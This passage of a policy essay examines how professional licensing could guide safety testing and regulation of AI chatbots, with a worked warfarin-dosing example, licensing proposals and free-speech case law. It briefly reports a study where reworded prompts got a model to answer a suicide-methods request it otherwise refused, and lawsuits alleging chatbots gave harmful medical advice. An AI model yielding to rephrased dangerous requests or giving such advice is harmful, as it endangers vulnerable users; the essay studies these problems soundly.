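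Most of the other lists also omit these uses. Annex III has no entry for companionship. Colorado's act on consequential decisions doesn't cover ordinary conversations, although the state has passed a separate act on chatbots, House Bill 26-1263.

Injury records are a better guide here, because hospitals treat people whether or not the activity that hurt them falls under a profession. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission collects reports of product-related injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments, and poison centres record calls about mushrooms and household chemicals. An evaluator could use these records to choose subjects such as ladders, power tools and foraging. Most of the records don't include whether the person had asked a chatbot, so they show where bad advice could hurt someone but not how often chatbots give it. They also rarely show how many people did the same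 thing safely, so a large number of ladder injuries may only mean that many people use ladders.

AI incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, often from the news. They probably include companion chatbots, because several families have sued over suicides they blame partly on a chatbot. Less dramatic harm is much easier to miss. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved, and a doctor treating a poisoned forager may not ask where the forager got advice. The number of incidents recorded for a use therefore depends on what victims discover and what journalists find interesting, as well as on how dangerous the use is.

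Insurers have better information about how common a loss is, since they know how many customers they cover as well as how many file claims. But claims data include only insured losses. A person who follows a chatbot's advice and eats a poisonous mushroom may have medical bills but no liability claim that names the chatbot. New AI uses also have little claims history, so the first premiums will partly be guesses.

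None of these records is a reliable guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, ten years of records have about a 90 percent chance of containing none (0.99 to the power of 10). An evaluator who relied only on past harm would probably leave out biological weapons.

### Sorting uses into two tiers

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators sort AI applications into two tiers. The high-risk tier might include medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and legal decisions, and would need oversight by a human expert and audits of the system's outputs after release. The lower-risk tier might include summarising, image generation and content recommendation, and would need only warnings and similar information for users.

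The proposal avoids relying on safety benchmarks because small changes in wording can alter the results. Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark, each in 20 versions with different formatting and surrounding instructions. Another model judged the 35,200 responses. Most models' scores varied by at least 5 percent between versions, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20 percent. Llama 3 8B refused a request for suicide methods in one version and answered it in another.

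These models were fairly small, and most are now old. The experiment measured whether they refused, so it doesn't show how well a model would respond to someone in distress. It seems a better argument for testing many wordings than for relying less on tests, since a test exposed the problem.

More fundamentally, Stanovsky and colleagues object that no set of test questions can guarantee how a model will behave after release. A car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. That is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but human review can't guarantee safety either. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that reviewers can start approving outputs without really checking them, and want research on how to keep reviewers engaged.

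The proposal is less helpful for deciding what belongs on the list. It gives examples of each tier but no rule for sorting uses into them, which it leaves to regulators. Two of its high-risk examples, medicine and law, would already be on the licence map. Its low-risk examples can be dangerous in the wrong setting. A summary of a hospital discharge letter could kill a patient if it left out an instruction to stop taking warfarin.

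### Comparing the methods

The table shows which methods would list each use. "Partly" means a method covers only some versions of the use, and "open" means the two-tier proposal leaves the choice to regulators. Some ratings are matters of judgement.

| AI use | Licence map | EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Frontier frameworks | Incident, injury and insurance data | Two-tier proposal |
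|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient on a warfarin dose | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Designing a beam for a house | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Open |
| Advising a tenant on an eviction | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Open |
| Scoring people for jobs or loans | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Open |
| Choosing tenants | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Open |
| Deciding who gets public benefits | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Open |
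| Controlling a factory robot | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Open |
| Talking to a lonely user about self-harm | No | No | No | No | Yes | Open |
| Identifying wild mushrooms | No | No | No | No | Yes | Open |
| Guiding a householder's wiring | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Open |
| Helping to make a biological weapon | No | No | No | Yes | No | Open |
| Helping to plan a cyberattack | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Open |

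The licence map and Colorado's act cover none of the same uses in this table, so using both would give an evaluator a lot more coverage with little duplication. Records of past harm cover the widest range of uses, but only after someone has been hurt. The number of ticks in a column isn't a fair score, because a different choice of rows would change it.

Combining the lists is probably the most sensible way to choose evaluations. An evaluator could start with licensed work, add the entries in Annex III and the capabilities in the frontier frameworks, and then search injury records for anything still missing. That last step would add diving instruction if its own safety rules had not already done so.

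A combined list would be much less useful for restricting AI uses, because the uses on it need different safeguards. Someone refused a loan may need an explanation and an appeal, a factory robot may need a speed limit that the model can't override, and a model should refuse a request for help with a biological weapon. Review by a licensed professional would suit few of the uses that the licence map misses.

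### What licensing offers that the other methods don't

Although licensing misses many high-stakes uses, it gives evaluators practical help that the other lists mostly lack, such as a way to identify experts. An evaluator who wants to test warfarin advice can look up pharmacists in a public register and be reasonably confident that they know the basics. An evaluator of hiring software has no equivalent register. They might need a statistician, an employment lawyer and an experienced recruiter, and would have to judge their competence without much help.

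Licensed professions also leave unusually detailed records of their mistakes. In the United States, the National Practitioner Data Bank has collected malpractice payments and disciplinary actions against health professionals since 1990, and published board decisions often describe what went wrong. Evaluators could turn such cases into test questions, but they would have to add others, because boards don't hear about every error and models may make mistakes that people rarely make. Still, a malpractice case usually contains far more clinical detail than a news report about a chatbot.

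Perhaps most usefully, a list of reserved acts describes what someone does, whatever they call the service. Annex III of the EU AI Act mostly depends on a system's intended use, which is hard to pin down for a chatbot that people use for almost everything. In Ontario, communicating a diagnosis can be a controlled act even if the service is sold as a friendly chat. An evaluator can look for that act in a transcript without knowing what the company intended.

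Evaluators could define the uses that licensing misses by specific acts, as scope-of-practice rules do. "Companionship" is too vague to test, but "replying to someone who mentions suicide" and "telling someone that a wild plant is safe to eat" are specific enough. Developers can test AI systems on these acts even if no law reserves them for licensed professionals.

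## How could a licensing rule be turned into a test for a model?

An evaluator can turn a reserved act into a test by breaking it into specific requests, asking practitioners which errors would be severe, and measuring how often people make the same errors. Licensing also suggests using the result to decide how much independence a model gets. Many professions give trainees independence in stages and can withdraw it, and several proposals would treat medical AI the same way. But the comparison with people is only partly valid, because a model can be very good at one task and dangerous at a closely related one, and its developer can change it overnight.

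### From a statute to a set of cases

Licensing bodies already turn broad scopes of practice into exams. In an OECD chapter on testing AI with occupational exams, Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman describe the usual American method. Exam developers survey practitioners to learn which tasks are most important and most frequent. They then write a blueprint that sets the weight of each subject and the difficulty and format of the questions. Experts in the occupation help write questions that fit the blueprint.

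An evaluator could adapt this in five steps:

1. List the reserved acts in the practice act and drop those that need hands.
2. Match each remaining act to requests that people really send to chatbots, including requests that the law exempts.
3. Have practitioners write cases based on those requests and agree in advance what counts as a severe error.
4. Give the same cases to human practitioners and set the pass mark against their results.
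5. Decide, before anyone sees the results, how much supervision each possible result would require.

This kind of test differs most from an ordinary exam in how it matches acts to requests. A pharmacy exam reflects pharmacists' daily work, but a chatbot gets whatever people ask, even late at night, and they often leave out the important fact. Conversation logs would be the best source of test cases, but AI companies hold most of the logs.

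The pass mark also needs more thought for a model than for a person. Some licensing exams require a fixed score, such as 60 percent, and others pass candidates by rank. A fixed score could pass a model whose wrong answers are all lethal, while ranking models against each other would pass the best ones even if all of them were unsafe. Comparing the model with people avoids both problems, but the result depends on which people are chosen. A model might do better than the average pharmacist but worse than a specialist, and a patient without the model might use a search engine instead of consulting either.

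### Tonight's warfarin dose, from start to finish

People on warfarin have regular blood tests to measure their INR, a number that rises as the blood becomes slower to clot. Many patients should stay between 2 and 3, because a lower number means more risk of a clot and a higher one means more risk of a bleed. A doctor or pharmacist uses the result to adjust the dose, which in Ontario falls under the controlled act of prescribing. A matching request to a model might be, "My INR was 3.4 today and I take 5 mg a day. What should I take tonight?"

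All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the evaluators sort such requests into routine test results, results complicated by a new drug or illness, and cases where the patient may be bleeding. Pharmacists who run warfarin clinics write 3,500 cases. They define a severe error as a reply that would probably put the patient in hospital or kill them if the patient followed it. Omissions count, such as calculating the right dose but not telling someone with a fresh head injury to go to hospital.

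Another 70 pharmacists answer 50 cases each, which provides the human comparison. Two graders then mark every reply without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. The model passes a group of cases if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate is below the pharmacists' rate. (A real test should also allow for uncertainty in the pharmacists' rate.)

| Type of question | Share of real requests | Cases | Model's severe errors | Upper end of the model's interval | Pharmacists' severe errors |
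|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine result | 80% | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) | 0.5% | 20 (1%) |
| New drug or illness | 18% | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 1.8% | 15 (1.5%) |
| Possible bleeding | 2% | 500 | 20 (4%) | 6.1% | 5 (1%) |

The model passes on routine results but fails badly on possible bleeding. It made fewer errors than the pharmacists in cases with a new drug or illness, but 1,000 cases are too few to be confident that it is better.

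A single overall score would have hidden that failure. When each type of question is weighted by how often people ask it, the model's severe error rate is 0.42 percent and the pharmacists' is 1.09 percent, so the model looks more than twice as safe.

The evaluators could then set a different level of supervision for each group. The model might answer routine questions alone, with pharmacists checking a sample afterwards. A pharmacist would approve each answer about a new drug or illness. Anyone who might be bleeding would get no dose, only instructions to seek urgent help.

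This works only if the model can sort each question into the right group. A patient may not know that black stools are a sign of bleeding, and so may not mention them. Some test cases should therefore look routine until the model asks the right question.

### How a good score still injures people

Suppose people send the model 100,000 of these requests a week, of which 80,000 are routine. Suppose also that one person in four acts on a bad answer before anyone corrects it, and that one in ten of those people is seriously injured. The number of serious injuries from routine questions is then

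80,000 × 0.002 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 4 a week

or 208 a year, all from the group of questions on which the model did best. On the same assumptions, a pharmacist who answers 50 routine questions a week would injure someone about once every 18 months. The pharmacist is five times as likely to get any one answer badly wrong, but nobody would notice a pattern.

Whether 208 injuries would justify a restriction depends on what the patients would have done otherwise. If they would all have asked pharmacists, there would have been 1,040 injuries a year, so the model prevents 832. If they would have kept to a dosing plan from their clinic, the model might well be causing most of the 208. The model would score the same against a pass mark based on pharmacists in both cases, so evaluators would also need to find out where patients get their advice now.

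Testing gets harder as models improve. Halving the routine error rate to 0.1 percent would prevent 104 injuries a year, but a developer would need to test each version on roughly 23,500 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At error rates this low, careful monitoring of real use is likely to be more informative than a larger exam.

### A residency for software

Medical graduates who pass their exams first treat patients under supervision, which loosens as they show they can manage, and a board can later suspend a doctor who performs badly. These stages are a useful pattern for AI because they give an evaluator options between approval and a ban when a system's results are middling. Utah's prescription pilot, with its plan to withdraw doctors in three phases, is a rough version of this approach.

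Eric Bressman, who criticised Utah for launching without data on renewals, had set out a fuller scheme with three co-authors in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a post from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises it. An AI system would take "national board examinations" in defined competencies, then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited health systems. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could set tighter limits than the licence and switch the system off if it missed local quality targets.

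Every year the system would retake updated tests, and its clinical results would go to a board. The board could put the system on probation, require a patch or revoke its licence. It would publish any disciplinary action. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable while the licence was restricted or the work was high-risk, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy. This shift in liability seems right in principle, since a supervisor who no longer sees individual cases can't prevent errors in them.

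Ideally, the scheme would have a new federal board, and the FDA would assess systems before release so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. Penn LDI also describes a proposal by Bergman and colleagues for Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Both groups acknowledge that the government doesn't yet have the capacity to do this.

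### The Cicero Institute's bill

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies to provide care through AI. Its model AI Clinical Services Act would allow systems up to those that diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. The institute posted version 2.1 of the bill on 25 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

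A new company would get a provisional licence for two years. It could then get a full licence if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the requirements.

Version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (August 2026) lists clinical functions that would be useful to a test designer. They include recommending, changing or stopping treatment, interpreting laboratory tests, monitoring patients and triage, which Ontario's controlled acts leave out. Its definition of an adverse event includes "failure to escalate care", so it would also cover dangerous omissions.

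Whether a company needs a licence depends on how much the AI does by itself and how serious the patient's condition is. Fully autonomous systems always need one. Systems that only give information never do, and systems that suggest options generally need one only for critical or urgent conditions. A chatbot that suggests a warfarin dose to a stable patient but lets the patient decide would therefore probably be exempt, though it would need a licence if it ordered the new dose from a pharmacy. In the worked example, the routine questions that led to 208 people being injured a year could all be exempt.

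The exemption seems to have grown. The bill introduced in the Iowa Legislature exempted suggestions that the user was expected to "review, contextualize, and determine whether and how to act upon". Under Version 2.0, the user is expected only to determine how to proceed.

"Reasonably prudent" is also hard to use as a pass mark. The phrase resembles the courts' test for negligence, in which a jury looks back at one decision and asks whether a careful practitioner might have made it. Careful practitioners still make mistakes, so the phrase doesn't imply any particular error rate. Someone would have to choose the practitioners, the cases and the acceptable number of errors, and Version 2.0 leaves this to the state official in charge. The official may look at results for subgroups but doesn't have to, and one who used only the overall average would pass the warfarin model despite its record on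 bleeding.

Without the 90-day deadline, an agency could block a product indefinitely by never answering. An agency with a ready-made set of cases could run something like the warfarin test in that time. But most states have no such cases, and under the automatic rule an understaffed office would license systems it had not examined. Version 2.0 reduces this risk somewhat. It limits the automatic licence to 90 days and lets the state cap the number of patients or require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions before supervision ends.

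Other provisions make restrictions difficult. Version 2.0 presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies "a specific, data-backed safety risk". A rule that materially narrows what licensed AI may do needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board. Four members are health practitioners and one represents the public, so those five would still need a vote from one of the other four, who may come from fields such as technology, ethics or administration. The institute presents the voting rule as protection against doctors restricting competition, which is a reasonable worry given the history of licensing. Nonalgorithmic points out that the bill just as plainly serves the economic interests of AI companies.

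### The doctors' answer

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, rejects the idea of an AI doctor but does not reject every kind of licence for AI. *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, from the AMA's November 2026 meeting, answers "Not AI". The AMA described the policy as "drawing a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

A month earlier, the AMA had published a framework for AI that takes on clinical functions. Under it, a system should have to show evidence to gain authority and perform well to keep it. Nonalgorithmic quotes a footnote that defines "licensure" as permission for a system to operate "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". So the AMA could accept a licence to adjust routine warfarin doses while opposing one that made the software a provider. The worked example would support a fairly similar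 position.

The AMA's positions are still hard to reconcile. In June, its delegates adopted a policy that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the AMA, which leaves little authority for a system to earn. In March, some members had sought to go further with a resolution, AMA (2026), that cited the Cicero bill and called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

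In August, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) described another AMA framework, which accepts that individual tasks will change but keeps doctors central to care. Doctors have an obvious interest in keeping that role, but they also have an argument for it that doesn't depend on their interest. A system that matches doctors on 20 separate tasks may still be worse at noticing that the patient has a problem nobody asked about. Evaluators can test this by giving the system whole consultations with several problems in them. If the system did well, the AMA could no longer rely on this argument.

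### Does a pass mean the same thing for a model?

Licensing boards treat a good exam score as evidence of wider skills, but the medical exams showed that this is risky with a model. Staneva and colleagues explain that a machine's success on one task can't be attributed to a general ability that would carry over to another. For example, the hypothetical warfarin model's error rate is 20 times as high for possible bleeding as for routine results, a difference that would be very unusual in a pharmacist.

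One reply is to make the licence narrower. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) points to aviation, where pilots need a type rating for particular aircraft as well as a pilot's certificate. It suggests credentials could cover a specific way of working with AI instead of a whole profession. Bressman and colleagues similarly want licences for defined functions. This suits a pharmacy's dosing app but is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, because a user who starts with a dosing question can mention chest pain in the next message. Testing every function separately would also be expensive if each needed thousands of cases.

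Boards also assume that the person who passed the exam is the person who will practice. Pharmacists usually change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight without changing its name. A board could therefore approve one version of the model, together with its instructions and the tools it can use, and require a new test when any of them changes. Applied strictly, this rule would delay all changes, including safety fixes. A more practical rule might let the developer rerun the test cases automatically after a small change, with pharmacists grading only the replies that differ in substance. Some cases would have to stay secret so that the developer couldn't train the model on them.

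The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* argues that because AI changes, it should be licensed as a dynamic "clinical practice" rather than regulated as a static "product". But version 2.0 of the bill doesn't clearly require a new test after an update. Companies must keep a record of each version for two years so that the state can replay a decision. The bill exempts parts that companies can't access, and its example is general-purpose language models, which make the decisions in many products.

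Punishment is another difficulty. Nonalgorithmic argues that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, while the Cicero licence binds a company. The doctor the company names as medical director isn't automatically liable for what the AI does. The threat of losing a livelihood doesn't deter software, so any deterrent has to work on the company.

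That may be less of a loss than it sounds, since licensing boards often fail to discipline dangerous doctors, and a company that pays for every injury has a strong reason to test. The AMA's October brief on liability, which Nonalgorithmic also describes, would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Lovén raises the option of making whoever signs an AI-produced decision strictly liable for it, even if they were careful. Strict liability would be hard on a pharmacist who approves hundreds of answers a day, unless the employer or developer paid.

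Company liability works only if the company can pay. Version 2.0 requires malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients, with $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example. Three $1 million claims would exhaust that coverage, and the warfarin model injures four people a week. The bill also caps damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. Companies would therefore pay less for injuries when the least is known about their systems.

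Finally, a model repeats the same mistake everywhere it is used. A faulty update could give every patient on an antibiotic the same wrong dose, whereas a thousand pharmacists won't all forget that the antibiotic interacts with warfarin. A single repair can also correct the model everywhere, which is an advantage over retraining a thousand pharmacists, so the amount of harm depends largely on how quickly someone notices the error.

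If an update tripled the warfarin model's routine error rate from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, it would cause eight extra serious injuries a week. The annual performance reports that version 2.0 requires might not show the change for most of a year, and by then about 400 more people could have been hurt. Companies must also report adverse events they know about, which might reveal the problem sooner. If pharmacists instead graded 2,000 randomly chosen routine answers each week, they would normally find about four severe errors, and about 12 after the update. An alarm set at nine errors would go off in the first week after the update about 85 percent of the time, with roughly one false alarm a year. At two minutes an answer, the grading would take 67 hours a week, which is less than two full-time jobs.

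## What is lost when AI is restricted along licensing lines?

People who have no professional to ask lose the most when AI is restricted along licensing lines, because they may have nothing better to turn to. In the United States, many such restrictions also risk violating the constitutional right to free speech. Milder rules can prevent some of the harm these restrictions target while leaving most answers available.

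### People with nobody to ask

The shortage of help is especially severe in law. Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs* (2026). The corporation funds legal aid groups, which turn away 49 percent of the eligible people who ask for help. It published these figures while asking Congress for about four times its current budget, so it had a reason to stress the need. The 92 percent figure comes from a 2021 survey reported in *The Justice Gap* (Slosar, 2022), so it predates ChatGPT.

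Debt collection lawsuits show what can happen when people go without legal help. They make up about a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts. In 70 to 90 percent of them, the person sued never responds and loses automatically, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2d Cir. 2025). Some of these people owe nothing. New York has reduced the response to a one-page checkbox form, but one box is for "laches", a legal doctrine about unreasonable delay in suing.

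Most people who ask a chatbot about their health can probably see a doctor too. A poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 32 percent of American adults had used AI for health advice in the past year, while 80 percent had asked a health professional. Most AI users wanted a quick answer, but 19 percent said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see someone, as did 32 percent of those with household incomes below $40,000. Eighteen percent cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

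The loss may fall most unevenly in mental health. In the same poll, 30 percent of uninsured adults had asked AI for mental health advice, compared with 14 percent of insured adults. People who can't pay for a therapist therefore probably lose the most under the laws in the seven states that Ruder lists, although many of them can still talk to a general-purpose assistant.

Even people who have a good doctor can't always reach them, for example when deciding at midnight whether to take a warfarin tablet. PBS reports that in a separate Gallup poll, about four in ten people who used AI for health wanted help outside normal business hours.

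### What people would do instead

For these people, the right comparison for a chatbot's answer may be no advice at all. Polls don't settle this, because pollsters ask why people use AI, not what they would do if it refused to answer. Some would see a doctor. Gallup found that 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what AI told them, and some of those visits were presumably needed. Others might turn to social media, where the advice could easily be worse. In a June 2026 KFF poll, only 36 percent of people who used social media for health information said they followed up with a doctor most of the time.

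The Oxford trial of medical chatbots is the best experimental evidence on what patients would lose. People using 2024 models did no better than people using a search engine or whatever else they normally used, so they would have lost little if those models had been banned. Patients would lose more if the banned model did help them.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters what people would do without a chatbot. Suppose 600 people in a city face debt lawsuits that they could win. A chatbot persuades half of those who would have ignored the lawsuit to respond, and everyone else uses it instead of their usual help. It ruins one good defence in ten, and everyone else who responds wins. In the first city, 80 percent of people would ignore the lawsuit without the chatbot, which is typical of New York. The other figures are invented.

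| | 80% would ignore the lawsuit | 10% would ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases lost without the chatbot | 480 | 60 |
| Extra people who respond | 240 | 30 |
| Extra people who win | 216 | 27 |
| Other people whose defence it ruins | 12 | 54 |
| Net effect | 204 more wins | 27 fewer wins |

A ban would do serious damage in the first city and some good in the second, though the chatbot is equally accurate in both. For a ban to help, the chatbot would have to ruin two-thirds of good defences in the first city, but only about one in 19 in the second. As with the warfarin model, a test that compared the chatbot only with professionals would not show this difference.

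### Refusals and disclaimers

A refusal deprives the user of an answer that could have been given with a disclaimer. Chatbots now rarely give even the disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined models from 2022 to 2025. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that the study used 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms, and that only about 1 percent of the 2025 outputs warned that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

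Telling the user to consult a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer, so an answer that told someone to have a mole checked this week would count as having none, even though it might be much more useful than a standard line about not being a doctor. The 1 percent figure is good evidence that disclaimers have nearly vanished, but it is only weak evidence that the advice has become reckless.

Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that researchers worry users will overestimate how reliable the answers are if there are no disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab has given a similar warning. They may be right, but a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones, and people soon learn to skip it.

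The study didn't measure refusals, and fewer disclaimers don't necessarily mean fewer refusals. There is little evidence on how often chatbots refuse to give licensed advice. ChatGPT evidently still drafts contracts, and plaintiffs in recent lawsuits complain that it answered medical questions, not that it refused them. A useful study would count refusals of ordinary questions separately from refusals of dangerous ones and record what users did next.

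### Who decides what counts as professional work

Professions that could lose work to AI often help decide which work is reserved for them. State bar associations, for example, typically control who can practise law, as Bloomberg Government notes. A lawyer who says that a chatbot's advice on a tenancy is legal practice may be right, but also has an interest in saying so. Trades have long lobbied for their own licences, which is a good reason to want evidence from outside the profession.

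But self-interest doesn't explain all the support for these rules. Upsolve, the non-profit in the New York case, wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to give free advice on the debt form. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal aid organisations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups sided with the state. Legal aid lawyers already turn people away, so they had little business to lose. The National Center for Access to Justice and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, supported Upsolve.

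The professions' strongest reply is that lawyers and doctors owe their clients a duty of care, and clients can sue them for malpractice. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim needs some kind of contract to give advice, which ChatGPT's users would struggle to show. Some people are suing anyway. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive. If such claims succeed, chatbot users will have some of the protection that clients have.

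Professionals must also keep secrets. Courts generally can't make a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence, but a chatbot's user can't count on the same protection. In KFF's March poll, 77 percent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41 percent of people who had used AI for health had uploaded such information. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced New York's chatbot bill, gave data security as one of her reasons, according to TechRadar's *New York lawmakers move to block AI chatbots from giving legal or medical advice*. A privacy law could address this problem without stopping the chatbot from answering.

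Fluent answers may also persuade people more than they should. KFF found that 92 percent of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the replies, and 69 percent trusted AI to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of people who hadn't used it. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, but patients often can't tell whether advice was right, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy.

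The lack of a professional duty of care and confidentiality is a good reason to prefer a lawyer to a chatbot, but a weaker reason to take the chatbot away from someone who has no lawyer, because that person would still have neither protection. Overtrust is a stronger reason for restriction, since a confident wrong answer can leave a person worse off than no answer.

### Advice as protected speech

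The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far governments can regulate advice as if it were conduct. Roughly, a law that regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally needs just a reasonable justification. A law that regulates speech without regard to its content faces "intermediate scrutiny", which means it must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Laws that target particular content usually face "strict scrutiny", which few laws pass.

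*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to make certain statements to clients. The Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category. It allowed lighter review of laws that make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts, and of laws that regulate conduct and restrict speech only incidentally. A state therefore can't avoid a free-speech challenge by calling a chatbot's answer the practice of medicine, but it can probably require a notice that the user is talking to software.

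The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to therapy in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law, and the court ruled 8–1 for her on 31 March. It found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because counsellors could express support for a client's gender transition but could not try to change the client's gender identity. The court held that the lower courts had not reviewed the law strictly enough and sent the case back to them.

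After *Chiles*, a state would struggle to defend a law that let chatbots give only one side of a disputed question about treatment. How courts would rule on a ban on all chatbot diagnoses is harder to predict, because such a ban doesn't favour a viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that viewpoint-neutral laws raise a "different and more difficult question", which the court left open.

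The court also contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a client must prove an injury caused by a breach of duty. This suggests that a state law letting injured users sue over careless answers is more likely to survive in court than one that fines companies for answering at all. Critics doubt that malpractice law is enough, and one asked on SCOTUSblog whether a state could still forbid therapists to advise patients to commit suicide. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought the ruling threatened states' power to regulate medical care.

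A state may need evidence of harm as well. Ronald Hines, a retired Texas vet who still held a licence, emailed advice to pet owners without examining their animals. Nobody had complained or alleged that he had harmed an animal, but the state fined him $500 and put him on probation for a year. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, concluded in *Hines v. Pardue* (Willett, 2024) that Texas was regulating speech and that its rule failed even intermediate scrutiny. The state had not shown that the harms were real, and it already let doctors treat human patients remotely without an in-person examination. The Supreme Court declined to hear Texas's appeal in April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice, which represented Hines.

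If other courts follow *Hines*, a state that wants to ban chatbots from giving some kind of advice will need to show that the advice hurts people. A domain safety evaluation could provide that evidence, or show that the ban was unnecessary. But a court might find it easier to believe that an untested chatbot is dangerous than to believe the same of Hines, who had worked as a vet for nearly four decades.

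The New York debt case has so far gone the other way. The Second Circuit agreed that legal advice is speech, but held that New York's ban on unlicensed practice is content-neutral and faces only intermediate scrutiny. In March 2026 a lower court upheld the ban without requiring evidence that Upsolve's advice would harm anyone. Judge Lewis Kaplan reasoned that Upsolve could publish its whole training guide, including when to raise each defence, and that the ban only stopped volunteers from applying it to someone's case (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026)). On that reasoning, a state could let a chatbot provide the guide but forbid it from telling a particular user which boxes to tick.

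Kaplan also relied on the fact that anyone may give individual advice after getting a licence. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, which can't go to law school, so a licence requirement amounts to a ban unless the state creates a licence for software. According to Shapiro and Burrus in *Amicus Brief*, their summary of the Manhattan Institute's brief supporting Upsolve, the case has returned to the Second Circuit, where the important question is whether the state must produce evidence of harm.

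None of these cases involved AI, nor did Mats Järlström's dispute with Oregon's engineering board. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* questions whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and, if so, whose. The technology industry group NetChoice, by contrast, reads *Chiles* as a "direct warning" to states that want to prohibit certain outputs or require disclosures. If courts decide that the output isn't speech, states will have much more freedom to regulate it, although users might still claim a right to receive the information.

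Other countries lack a limit this strict. Many protect free expression but allow proportionate restrictions. Ontario makes it an offence for an unlicensed person to communicate certain diagnoses. In these places, the main argument against restricting chatbots is the loss to users.

### Milder measures

Governments and companies have at least four options that take less away from users than a ban on licensed advice.

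| Measure | What users lose | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | Almost nothing | Mistaking software for a person | Doesn't improve the answers |
| Ban on false credentials | Almost nothing | Trust based on an invented licence | Doesn't cover bad advice from a chatbot that claims no licence |
| Referral in emergencies | Little, if the chatbot still answers | Delay in getting urgent help | The model must recognise the emergency |
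| Release conditional on test results | The use, until the model passes | Severe errors that the tests can detect | Delay, cost and gaps in the tests |

In *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots*, Moen (2026) counts twelve laws in eleven states that already require companion chatbots to disclose that they are software and to refer users in crisis to help. Disclosure matters most when a chatbot plays a human character. Most people who ask a general assistant about a drug already know that it is software, so the notice probably changes little for them.

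A ban on false credentials is the easiest to justify, since nobody benefits from an invented licence number. Compliance is also easy to check, as White showed by asking chatbots for a licence number, and US courts have long excluded fraud from the usual protection for speech. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* (2026) argues that companies will soon remove such claims to avoid lawsuits like Pennsylvania's. The harder cases are conversations in which a chatbot claims no licence but drifts from emotional support into assessment and treatment.

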